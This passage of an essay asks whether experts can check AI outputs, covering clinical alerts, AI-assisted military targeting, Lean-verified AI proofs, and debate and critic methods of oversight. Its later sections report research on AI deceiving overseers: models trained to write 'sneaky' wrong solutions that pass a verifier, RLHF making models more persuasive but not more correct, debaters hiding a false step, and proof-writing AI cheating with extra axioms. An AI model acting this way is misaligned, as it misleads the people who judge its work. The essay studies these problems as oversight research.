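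Users need enough time to check a recommendation before the deadline, so a definition based on urgency alone would still be incomplete. The FDA exempts software that warns against giving certain beta-blockers to patients with asthma. A nurse may be about to hand over the pill, but checking the patient's record for asthma takes seconds. The FDA also describes software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. That decision isn't urgent, but the software fails because the doctor can't see which factors influenced the recommendation. Criterion 4 also sets no limit on the number of recommendations per hour, so software could pass even if it produced far more than a doctor could check.

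### Advice against the clock

The FDA states that automation bias increases in urgent situations, and cites a 2004 paper. Later experiments partly support this.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines for imaginary aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Sometimes two medicines would work, but the one that addressed more symptoms was better. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also named an intermediate symptom that led to its choice. People could easily use this to confirm that the recommended medicine would work, but it didn't show whether another medicine was better.

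In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks. During two of the blocks, an on-screen timer showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. In the table, second-best answers earn half a point, and overreliance means giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best.

| | Time per alien, without → with timer | Score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
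| No AI | 63 → 41 seconds | 58% → 59% | |
| AI's advice shown first | 48 → 39 seconds | 74% → 72% | 51% → 56% |
| Person answers first, then sees advice | 65 → 56 seconds | 75% → 75% | 37% → 42% |

The increase in overreliance when the advice came first could be due to chance. People who had worked with the timer also kept hurrying after it disappeared, which made the timed and untimed blocks hard to compare. In a second experiment, 316 people therefore worked either with a timer throughout or without one. This time, the timer significantly increased overreliance when the advice came first.

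Swaroop and colleagues nevertheless conclude that showing the advice first works better under time pressure, because it was faster and about as accurate overall. That is reasonable if all mistakes are equally serious. In a hospital, some mistakes are much worse than others, and avoiding them may be worth a few extra seconds. The AI's advice always came with an explanation, so the experiments can't show whether the explanation helped hurried people or just gave them more to read.

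Experts can also be swayed by wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. AI advice made them more accurate overall, but they also gave up correct estimates because of wrong advice, at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the experts rely more heavily on the wrong advice, so that their estimates got worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another online experiment with pathology experts, found that reliance on the AI increased under time pressure, though professional experience seemed to reduce it.

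### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early. The FDA lists a sepsis alarm among the products that fail Criterion 4. Yet clinicians at five hospitals reviewed thousands of sepsis alarms from TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University.

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

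Even when hospitals have enough staff to check every alert, some checks come late. Over two years, TREWS flagged 31,591 hospital visits, or about nine a day per hospital. At six minutes each, checking them would take less than an hour a day at each hospital, shared among many people. But clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They were less likely to respond after a day with many alerts.

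Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated, and 71% of those for patients who turned out to have sepsis. They were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient lacked typical symptoms or if it came in the evening or at night.

This pattern also makes the lower death rate harder to interpret. Adams and colleagues didn't assign patients at random. Clinicians probably confirmed the most obvious cases fastest, and those who responded quickly to alerts may have given better care in other ways. The study also measured how quickly clinicians responded, not how well they checked, so a doctor who confirmed every alert without reading it would have counted as prompt.

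*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) contrasts TREWS with the widely used Epic Sepsis Model. The Epic model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when researchers used data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Mirugwe concludes that it had learned to detect doctors' suspicions. Like the system that copied the family doctor's letter about gout, it often repeated what doctors already thought, when they no longer needed the warning. It also raised many false alarms. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. Mirugwe credits TREWS's better results largely to the nurses and doctors who helped design it, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

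Evidence from randomised trials is limited. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies, found only three that measured what happened in real care. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had AI alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* combined 36 studies, six of them randomised, and estimated that automated alerts reduced the risk of death by 29%. In intensive care, the estimated reduction was only 10% and could be due to chance. The effect may be smaller there because staff already watch patients closely. These results support using alerts, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from clinicians checking the alerts.

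### A thousand targets in a day

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) attributes the figure to *The Washington Post*, which partly credited AI for the speed.

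At a thousand strikes in a day, a single commander who reviewed every target that day would have had an average of at most 86 seconds for each. But the strike rate doesn't show how long reviews took, because many people can review targets at once and may have approved some before the war. Reviewing 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift would take 500 people if each review took four hours, but only 13 if each took six minutes.

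O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total reached 13,000 within a month, or about 430 a day. The first day's rate was more than twice that, as one would expect if planners had prepared many targets in advance, but this doesn't show how carefully anyone had checked them. Judging that would require knowing how many people reviewed the targets, how long they spent and how many they rejected. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, says, without giving figures, that operators have very little time to review targets and that mistakes will follow.

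One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. There are conflicting accounts of AI's part in it:

- Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.
- Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war largely did what their developers had programmed them to do, and that people may have been unable to keep up.
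- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to a September 2026 article in Outlook India.
- Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

The Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation by late November.

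More time to read an explanation might not have saved the school if outdated intelligence was the cause. If the records still listed the building as a military site, an explanation that cited them would have been faithful, and a reviewer who spent an hour reading them would have approved the strike. A recent photograph might have exposed the mistake in two minutes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* also argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

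Hurried people can make the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by the overwhelmed crew.

### What to do when there is too little time

If reviewers can't check every decision before the deadline, there are four main remedies. Here is how they might apply to sepsis alerts and air strikes.

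| Remedy | Sepsis alert | Air strike |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the action | Dangerous if the patient has sepsis | Often possible for a building, less so for a moving vehicle |
| Take a reversible first step | Give antibiotics and stop them if tests find no infection | Keep watching the target |
| Approve rules in advance | Agree which findings justify antibiotics without further review | Forbid strikes on listed schools and hospitals |
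| Audit a sample later | Re-examine some confirmed and some dismissed alerts | Compare some strikes with new images and reports from the ground |

Delaying the decision is the simplest remedy, and it makes sense when waiting would do less harm than the mistakes a check would prevent. People sometimes set the deadline themselves, as when commanders decide how many buildings to strike on the first day. An infection can worsen while doctors check, so if a patient may have sepsis, it is better to start antibiotics, which doctors can stop later. Antibiotics have side effects, but starting them gives doctors time to check without leaving the patient untreated. Commanders can also gain time by watching a target, but they can't reverse a strike once they launch it.

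Rules approved in advance follow from the last step of Wiener's argument. Experts can spend months on a rule that software then applies in a second. But the rule covers only situations they thought of, and it depends on current information. For example, a ban on striking schools protects only the schools on the list. The FDA also checks in advance, by examining a product before doctors use it on patients. How much this helps depends on the evidence the agency demands. Mirugwe reports that 96.4% of AI medical devices in the United States reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, without evidence from clinical trials.

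An audit comes too late for the people whose cases it covers, but it can reveal a fault before the fault harms others. It also needs far fewer reviewers than checking every decision beforehand. If 10 out of 1,000 decisions were wrong, auditors who recheck 100 at random would have a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake. If they recheck 200, the chance is 89%. They should include decisions not to act, or they will miss the sepsis patients whose alerts a doctor dismissed.

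Auditors must also be able to stop or at least slow the system when they find a serious fault. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson criticises the Pentagon for speeding up strikes without a rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. If strikes continued at 430 a day, about 3,000 more would take place during a week-long audit.

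## Can experts check answers they could not have found themselves?

Reviewers may be unable to check a long proof fully even when they have years. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611 and holds that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on computer calculations far too long to repeat by hand. The *Annals of Mathematics* sent it to twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all the calculations. The journal published it in 2005. By then Hales had started rewriting the proof in a form that a computer could check step by step, which he finished in 2014 with the help of about twenty colleagues.

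AI systems can now find proofs and write them in this checkable form. In autumn 2026 they solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades, and the specialists had to decide whether to believe the answers.

### What Lean guarantees

Many of these proofs came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians. He uses it mainly because its library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of checked mathematics.

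A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, and both depend on definitions. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), adds in *Lean* that users can export a proof and have a separate program check it again.

A Lean proof is therefore a certificate, like the path through the maze, except that a computer checks it. This lets someone who could never have found the proof and can't understand it confirm that it is correct.

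An AI system that writes the code might cheat, for example by assuming an extra axiom that makes the theorem easy. A tool called Comparator guards against this. The expert writes the theorem's statement in one file and the AI puts its proof in another. According to Reservoir, an index of Lean software, Comparator guarantees that the AI proved the expert's statement, that it used only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepted the proof.

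These guarantees assume that the kernel is correct. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, mentions that Lean has had a "soundness bug", a flaw that could let it accept a false theorem. Comparator can also run a second kernel, so that a false proof would have to get past both.

Checking an answer can require a powerful computer. Anthropic used AI to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while checking it, but the check succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

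### Does the statement say what the mathematician meant?

Lean's kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches what a mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a statement, though nobody could prove it.

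A translation mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because people will probably notice the second kind when nobody can prove the theorem. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* uses the example that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. An AI might translate this as "if *p* is prime and *p* equals 4, then *p* is odd". No prime equals 4, so the theorem applies to no numbers, yet Lean accepts the proof.

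A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such errors in a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, about 5,600 of which contain the crucial definitions. An expert reading one line a minute would need almost 12 eight-hour days to read those 5,600 lines, and in November 2026 Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

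Xena considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. The proof is evidence against many possible mistakes. If the code had misdescribed one of the groups, for example, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and unprovable. But the proof is no evidence that the definitions exclude groups that don't belong.

Software can make this reading easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) links each condition in a Lean theorem to the matching assumption in the original paper and marks any condition the paper leaves unstated. The paper's author can then confirm the statement without reading the proof. In one test on a paper about neural causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result. The test showed the author errors that ordinary review had missed.

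### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up.

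About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones did not. This is expected, since Lean would catch a wrong sign. But three withdrawals in a day are little evidence of how many of the other 400 or so manuscripts without code contain mistakes, because hardly anyone had had time to read them.

Even when a paper has Lean code, Lean may not have checked its main result. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a similar gap from December, in six papers about spaces that have the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth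 structure. Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also include a claim that there are infinitely many, which the checked theorem doesn't cover.

Even if Lean accepts the main theorem, the written proof may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT found the right factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and produced a valid proof. A student who submitted the faulty proof with the Lean code could truthfully have said that Lean had verified the theorem.

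The same mismatch occurred in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. For one estimate, the paper assumes bounds on four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code assumes bounds on five. The code therefore proves a weaker estimate, in a somewhat different way. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't say that the paper is wrong. But they want referees to read the paper as they would any other.

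They also prove that faithfully translating mathematical writing into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result covers every possible text, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, so it doesn't stop an expert from comparing one paper with its code, though that can take a long time.

| What Lean accepted | What the reader can rely on |
|---|---|
| The paper's main theorem, correctly stated | The theorem is true, but the written argument may contain errors |
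| A corollary or a step along the way | That result only |
| Nothing | Whatever the reader or other experts have checked by hand |

### VP ≠ VNP and matrix multiplication

Two results from late November show what experts do with a proof they haven't had time to understand. The first concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a 2-by-2 table with top row *a*, *b* and bottom row *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 quintillion products, but a shortcut computes the determinant in about 5,000 operations. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP.

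On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that the number of additions and multiplications required must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Lean had certified the proofs, which is more than a journal would normally demand. Aaronson is a leading complexity theorist, yet he described the methods "from what little I understand so far".

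The same day, the theorist Lance Fortnow explained the result's significance in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases and settles one of them with diagonalization, among the oldest techniques in the field. It hardly uses the algebraic geometry that a well-known research programme had developed for this question. Fortnow also explained that P ≠ NP, the most famous problem in computer science, doesn't follow, because the result covers only calculations made of additions and multiplications, and ordinary computers can do more. Aaronson agreed that the step was modest, and raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. Lean can't make these judgements, and the two experts could make them without refereeing the proof.

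The second result is about multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. With the method taught in schools, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by 8. In October OpenAI found a method that multiplies it by only about 4.8, which corresponds to an exponent of 9/4. On November 24 it proved that no method can do better. An expert can follow a new method step by step, but a proof that no method is faster has to cover methods nobody has thought of. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that OpenAI's paper is 111 pages long and came with a machine-checked proof of part of it.

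Experts who judged this result by its plausibility would have rejected it. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. Aaronson had expected a proof that it exceeds 2 to be almost as hard as P ≠ NP. Bill Gasarch had thought after October that 9/4 might be the best possible, but admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) to never having considered that anyone would prove it. When experts could not have found a result themselves, their sense of what is likely is a poor guide, and they need a check that doesn't depend on it.

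### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes checking a proof without understanding it. As a new graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, but could not give the intuition behind it when an adviser asked. Fortnow gained a real understanding only years later, after writing a different proof with a colleague.

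Many of the October papers left specialists in the same position. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems, approximations even slightly better than the known ones are infeasible to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, called the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, in text messages quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *Shtetl-Optimized*. It cited earlier work without explaining why known obstacles didn't apply, and its central construction was unlike anything in the field. Moshkovitz had to ask an OpenAI model what one key component achieved, and the model pieced together the answer from claims scattered across the paper. The proof came with a Lean certificate, so she could believe the result before she could follow the proof.

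Some of the difficulty is just bad writing. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games paper and got one. AI can also shorten proofs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A person reading one line a minute for eight hours a day would need 99 years to read the first version and about five months to read the second.

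People have also begun to explain and simplify the results. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the October method three weeks after its release. GPT-6.2 Astra produced the main ideas for a faster way to find the network of minimum total weight that connects a set of points, and the three computer scientists who had posed the problem verified the argument and then simplified it. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that mathematicians at Axiom write an explanation to go with each machine-checked proof.

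None of this is necessary for believing a theorem, but it matters to anyone who wants to adapt the method to another problem, and it helps people notice if the theorem isn't the one they meant to prove.

### Michie's human window

Chess machines have been stronger than human players for decades. Players seldom doubt that a machine's move is good, but they often can't see why. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, addressed this problem in the early 1980s by arguing that machine knowledge should stay within a "human window", the range that people can follow and use.

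Knowledge can be unusable for people because there is too much to remember or because applying it takes too much calculation. A table of the best chess move in every position takes no thought to use, but it is far too large to remember. A program that looks millions of positions ahead may follow short rules, but nobody can carry out the search in their head. The concepts that chess teachers use, such as a weak square or an exposed king, lie between these extremes, since they are few enough to learn and quick enough to apply.

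Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed a table of the best move for every chess position in which a king and queen face a king and rook. Textbooks treated this ending as a routine win for the queen. In 1977, the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win it against Thompson's program within the 50 moves that the rules allow. He failed because the program defended in ways that no human opponent would have thought of. After studying the ending, Browne tried again and won on the fiftieth move. The table's moves were provably the best, but it contained no explanation that Browne could have learned from directly.

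In 1988 Michie proposed a demanding test for systems that learn. Such a system should be able to teach people what it has discovered, so that they perform better than they would have by studying the same data alone.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) came close to this test in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers looked for concepts in its internal activity by comparing what happened when it considered a good line of play with what happened when it considered a worse one. They kept a concept only if it passed two tests:

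1. A weaker version of AlphaZero played better on new positions after training on examples of the concept.
2. The concept fitted AlphaZero's own games better than it fitted games between people, which suggested that it was new to human players.

The concepts had no names, so the researchers taught them by example. Four of the world's top grandmasters first tried to solve a set of puzzles without help. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the last set than on the first.

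With only four players, the improvement could be luck. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. There was also no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, which Michie's test requires, so some or all of the improvement may have come from warming up. Still, it is striking that top players could learn anything from a few unexplained examples.

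Learning a concept can help an expert check moves later, though the two are different tasks. A grandmaster who understands why AlphaZero gives up a pawn can judge whether the same idea works in another position. Anyone who doubts a particular move can also test it by playing it out against a strong program, but a doctor can't test a decision on a patient this way.

### Two AIs and a judge

Suppose a program claims that White can force checkmate in three moves. If Black has 20 possible replies to each of White's first two moves, a complete proof must cover 20 × 20 = 400 lines of play. But if a second program plays Black and chooses the best defence, a spectator needs to follow only one line. If that line ends in checkmate by White's third move, the claim is probably true.

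*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applied this idea to questions in general. Two AI systems defend different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person who is weaker than both decides who won. In theory, if both sides argue perfectly, a judge with little time can settle much harder problems by judging a debate than by checking a certificate. This depends on lying being harder than exposing a lie. In the paper's first experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

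A radiologist might hear one model argue that a pale patch on a scan is pneumonia and another argue that it is a collapsed lung. Arguing for different diagnoses would tend to make each model point out what the other left out. The radiologist would then see evidence against the decision, which a single rationale often omits.

Debate has helped people judge answers in several experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two answers to a question about a long story they hadn't read. Two language models with access to the story each defended one answer with quotations, and software marked the genuine ones. People chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debate with a single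 adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with the adviser.

But these judges lacked only information, and could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story. Someone who can't follow the mathematics in a proof lacks the ability to check it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using language models as judges. Debate helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge saw everything but was less capable than the debaters.

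Two papers from 2025 found similar results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about Covid more accurately after a debate than with one adviser, by 10% overall. Those who began with sceptical beliefs improved less. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues used four games to measure how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one. They considered a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players and on which a player with that advantage would expect to score about 91%. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in the debate game, but only 10% of the time when the stronger model was hiding a flaw in a program.

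### Critics and legible solutions

An AI critic points out possible errors for a person to check, which is a narrower task than debating. The traffic lights that warned physicians about ChatGPT's diagnoses gave only a verdict, while a critic also identifies where the error might be. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to review code, partly on programs in which people had planted mistakes. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time.

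The critic also flagged problems that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer imaginary problems than it did alone and found about as many real ones. This arrangement suits programming because the person can run the code to see whether the supposed mistake matters. But when a critic flags fluid around the lung as overlooked, the radiologist may be as unsure as before.

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*:

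1. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. A larger model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
3. The same larger model, in a second "sneaky" role, learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.
4. The verifier trained on both, and the process began again.

The researchers then gave the solutions to people who had little time to check them. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for right answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. But this model solved more problems than the helpful one.

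People also became worse at spotting the sneaky solutions. The training therefore produced both a model that writes more clearly and a model that deceives people better, and a company would have to be certain which one it was releasing. The training also required problems with known answers, because the researchers needed those answers to tell the verifier which solutions were correct.

### What if the judge rewards persuasion?

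All these methods train or choose AI systems according to what a judge accepts, so the systems can learn to exploit any predictable mistakes the judge makes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this happening in ordinary training on human approval (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People with a few minutes per question approved more wrong answers than before the training, by 24.1% on questions about a text and 18.3% on programming problems.

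Debate is meant to prevent this, because the other side gains by exposing the trick. Khan and colleagues found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. But an opponent can expose only the flaws it can find. Suppose a dishonest debater makes a 100-step argument in which one step is false but all look equally sound. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the false step. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

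Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, so it no longer loses just because it can't locate the mistake. This works in theory if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Some real arguments meet that condition, such as a diagnosis supported by several independent tests, but a long proof doesn't, because one false step can invalidate it.

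### Where experts can confirm more than they could find

Experts can safely accept an answer they could not have found themselves when something other than their judgement settles whether it is right. How often that happens depends on the field.

| Field | What can settle the answer | What the expert still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement says what was meant |
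| Programming | Tests, and sometimes a formal proof | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter |
| Chess | Playing the move out against a strong program | Whether people can use the idea |
| Questions about a document | The relevant passage | Whether the rest of the document changes its meaning |
| Medical diagnosis | A decisive test, if one exists | Whether to order it, and what to do in the meantime |
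| Loans and reoffending | Nothing until after the decision | Nearly everything |

Answers that experts could not have found themselves are much easier to check in mathematics than in other fields. Programming comes next, but a program can pass a thousand tests and fail the next one. Programmers could use Lean to prove that a program meets its specification, but a person would still have to check that the specification is right, just as someone has to check that a formal theorem states what was intended.

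In medicine, whether a doctor can check an answer they could not have found depends on the case. Suppose a young adult has had a tremor and liver trouble for months, and an AI suggests Wilson's disease, a rare inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body. A family doctor may never have seen a case and might not have thought of it. But the doctor can have a laboratory measure the patient's copper, and a specialist can look for the brown rings that copper often leaves in the eyes. These tests can confirm the diagnosis even if the AI's explanation was poor, and the doctor needs only enough knowledge to order them and read the results.

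However, if only one in 20 suggestions of this kind is right, doctors will test 20 patients to find one with the disease. That is worthwhile if the test is a blood test and the illness is treatable. It would not be if the only decisive test were an operation on the brain, and the doctor would have to rely on the system's record and on how convincing its reasons seemed.

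## What does the law require an explanation to contain?

Laws on explanations mostly concern decisions like lending, where nobody can know whether the decision was right until the borrower repays or defaults. They usually require that the explanation go to the person affected, who is seldom an expert. But that person can show it to a lawyer or a debt adviser, so it still matters whether an expert could check it.

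### A ten-euro phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, people can generally contest them, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. They can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

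The regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts the resulting 2017 dispute, in which Goodman and Flaxman argued that the regulation created such a right and Wachter and colleagues argued that it didn't.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled this question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated CK's credit as too poor. When CK asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent CK a score that indicated very good credit.

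An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more. CK sued again, and the court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the formula, the value that CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of scores that the same calculation had produced over a year, so that CK could verify this information.

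The CJEU held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, and neither is describing every step, because most people couldn't follow either. The company can't use the system's complexity as an excuse. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK the extent to which different data would have changed the result. That would be a counterfactual, such as "If you had lived at your address for three years instead of one, you would have passed."

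The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must be faithful, so a company breaks the law if it gives sensible reasons that its system didn't use. But CK couldn't have detected this by reading the explanation, and the judges didn't require the company to give CK the list of scores that would have helped.

A regulator or a court may be able to detect it. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An expert advising the authority could therefore compare the explanation with the formula, even if CK never saw the formula. The CJEU also ruled that the GDPR does not permit a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

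US courts have been more willing to accept secrecy. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites the case of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The courts allowed its formula to stay secret because there were separate reasons for the decision.

### When a person makes the final decision

These GDPR rules cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside them. The CJEU narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. But if a loan officer studies each application and gives the score little weight, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

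Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, even if people took part in making it. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanations. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

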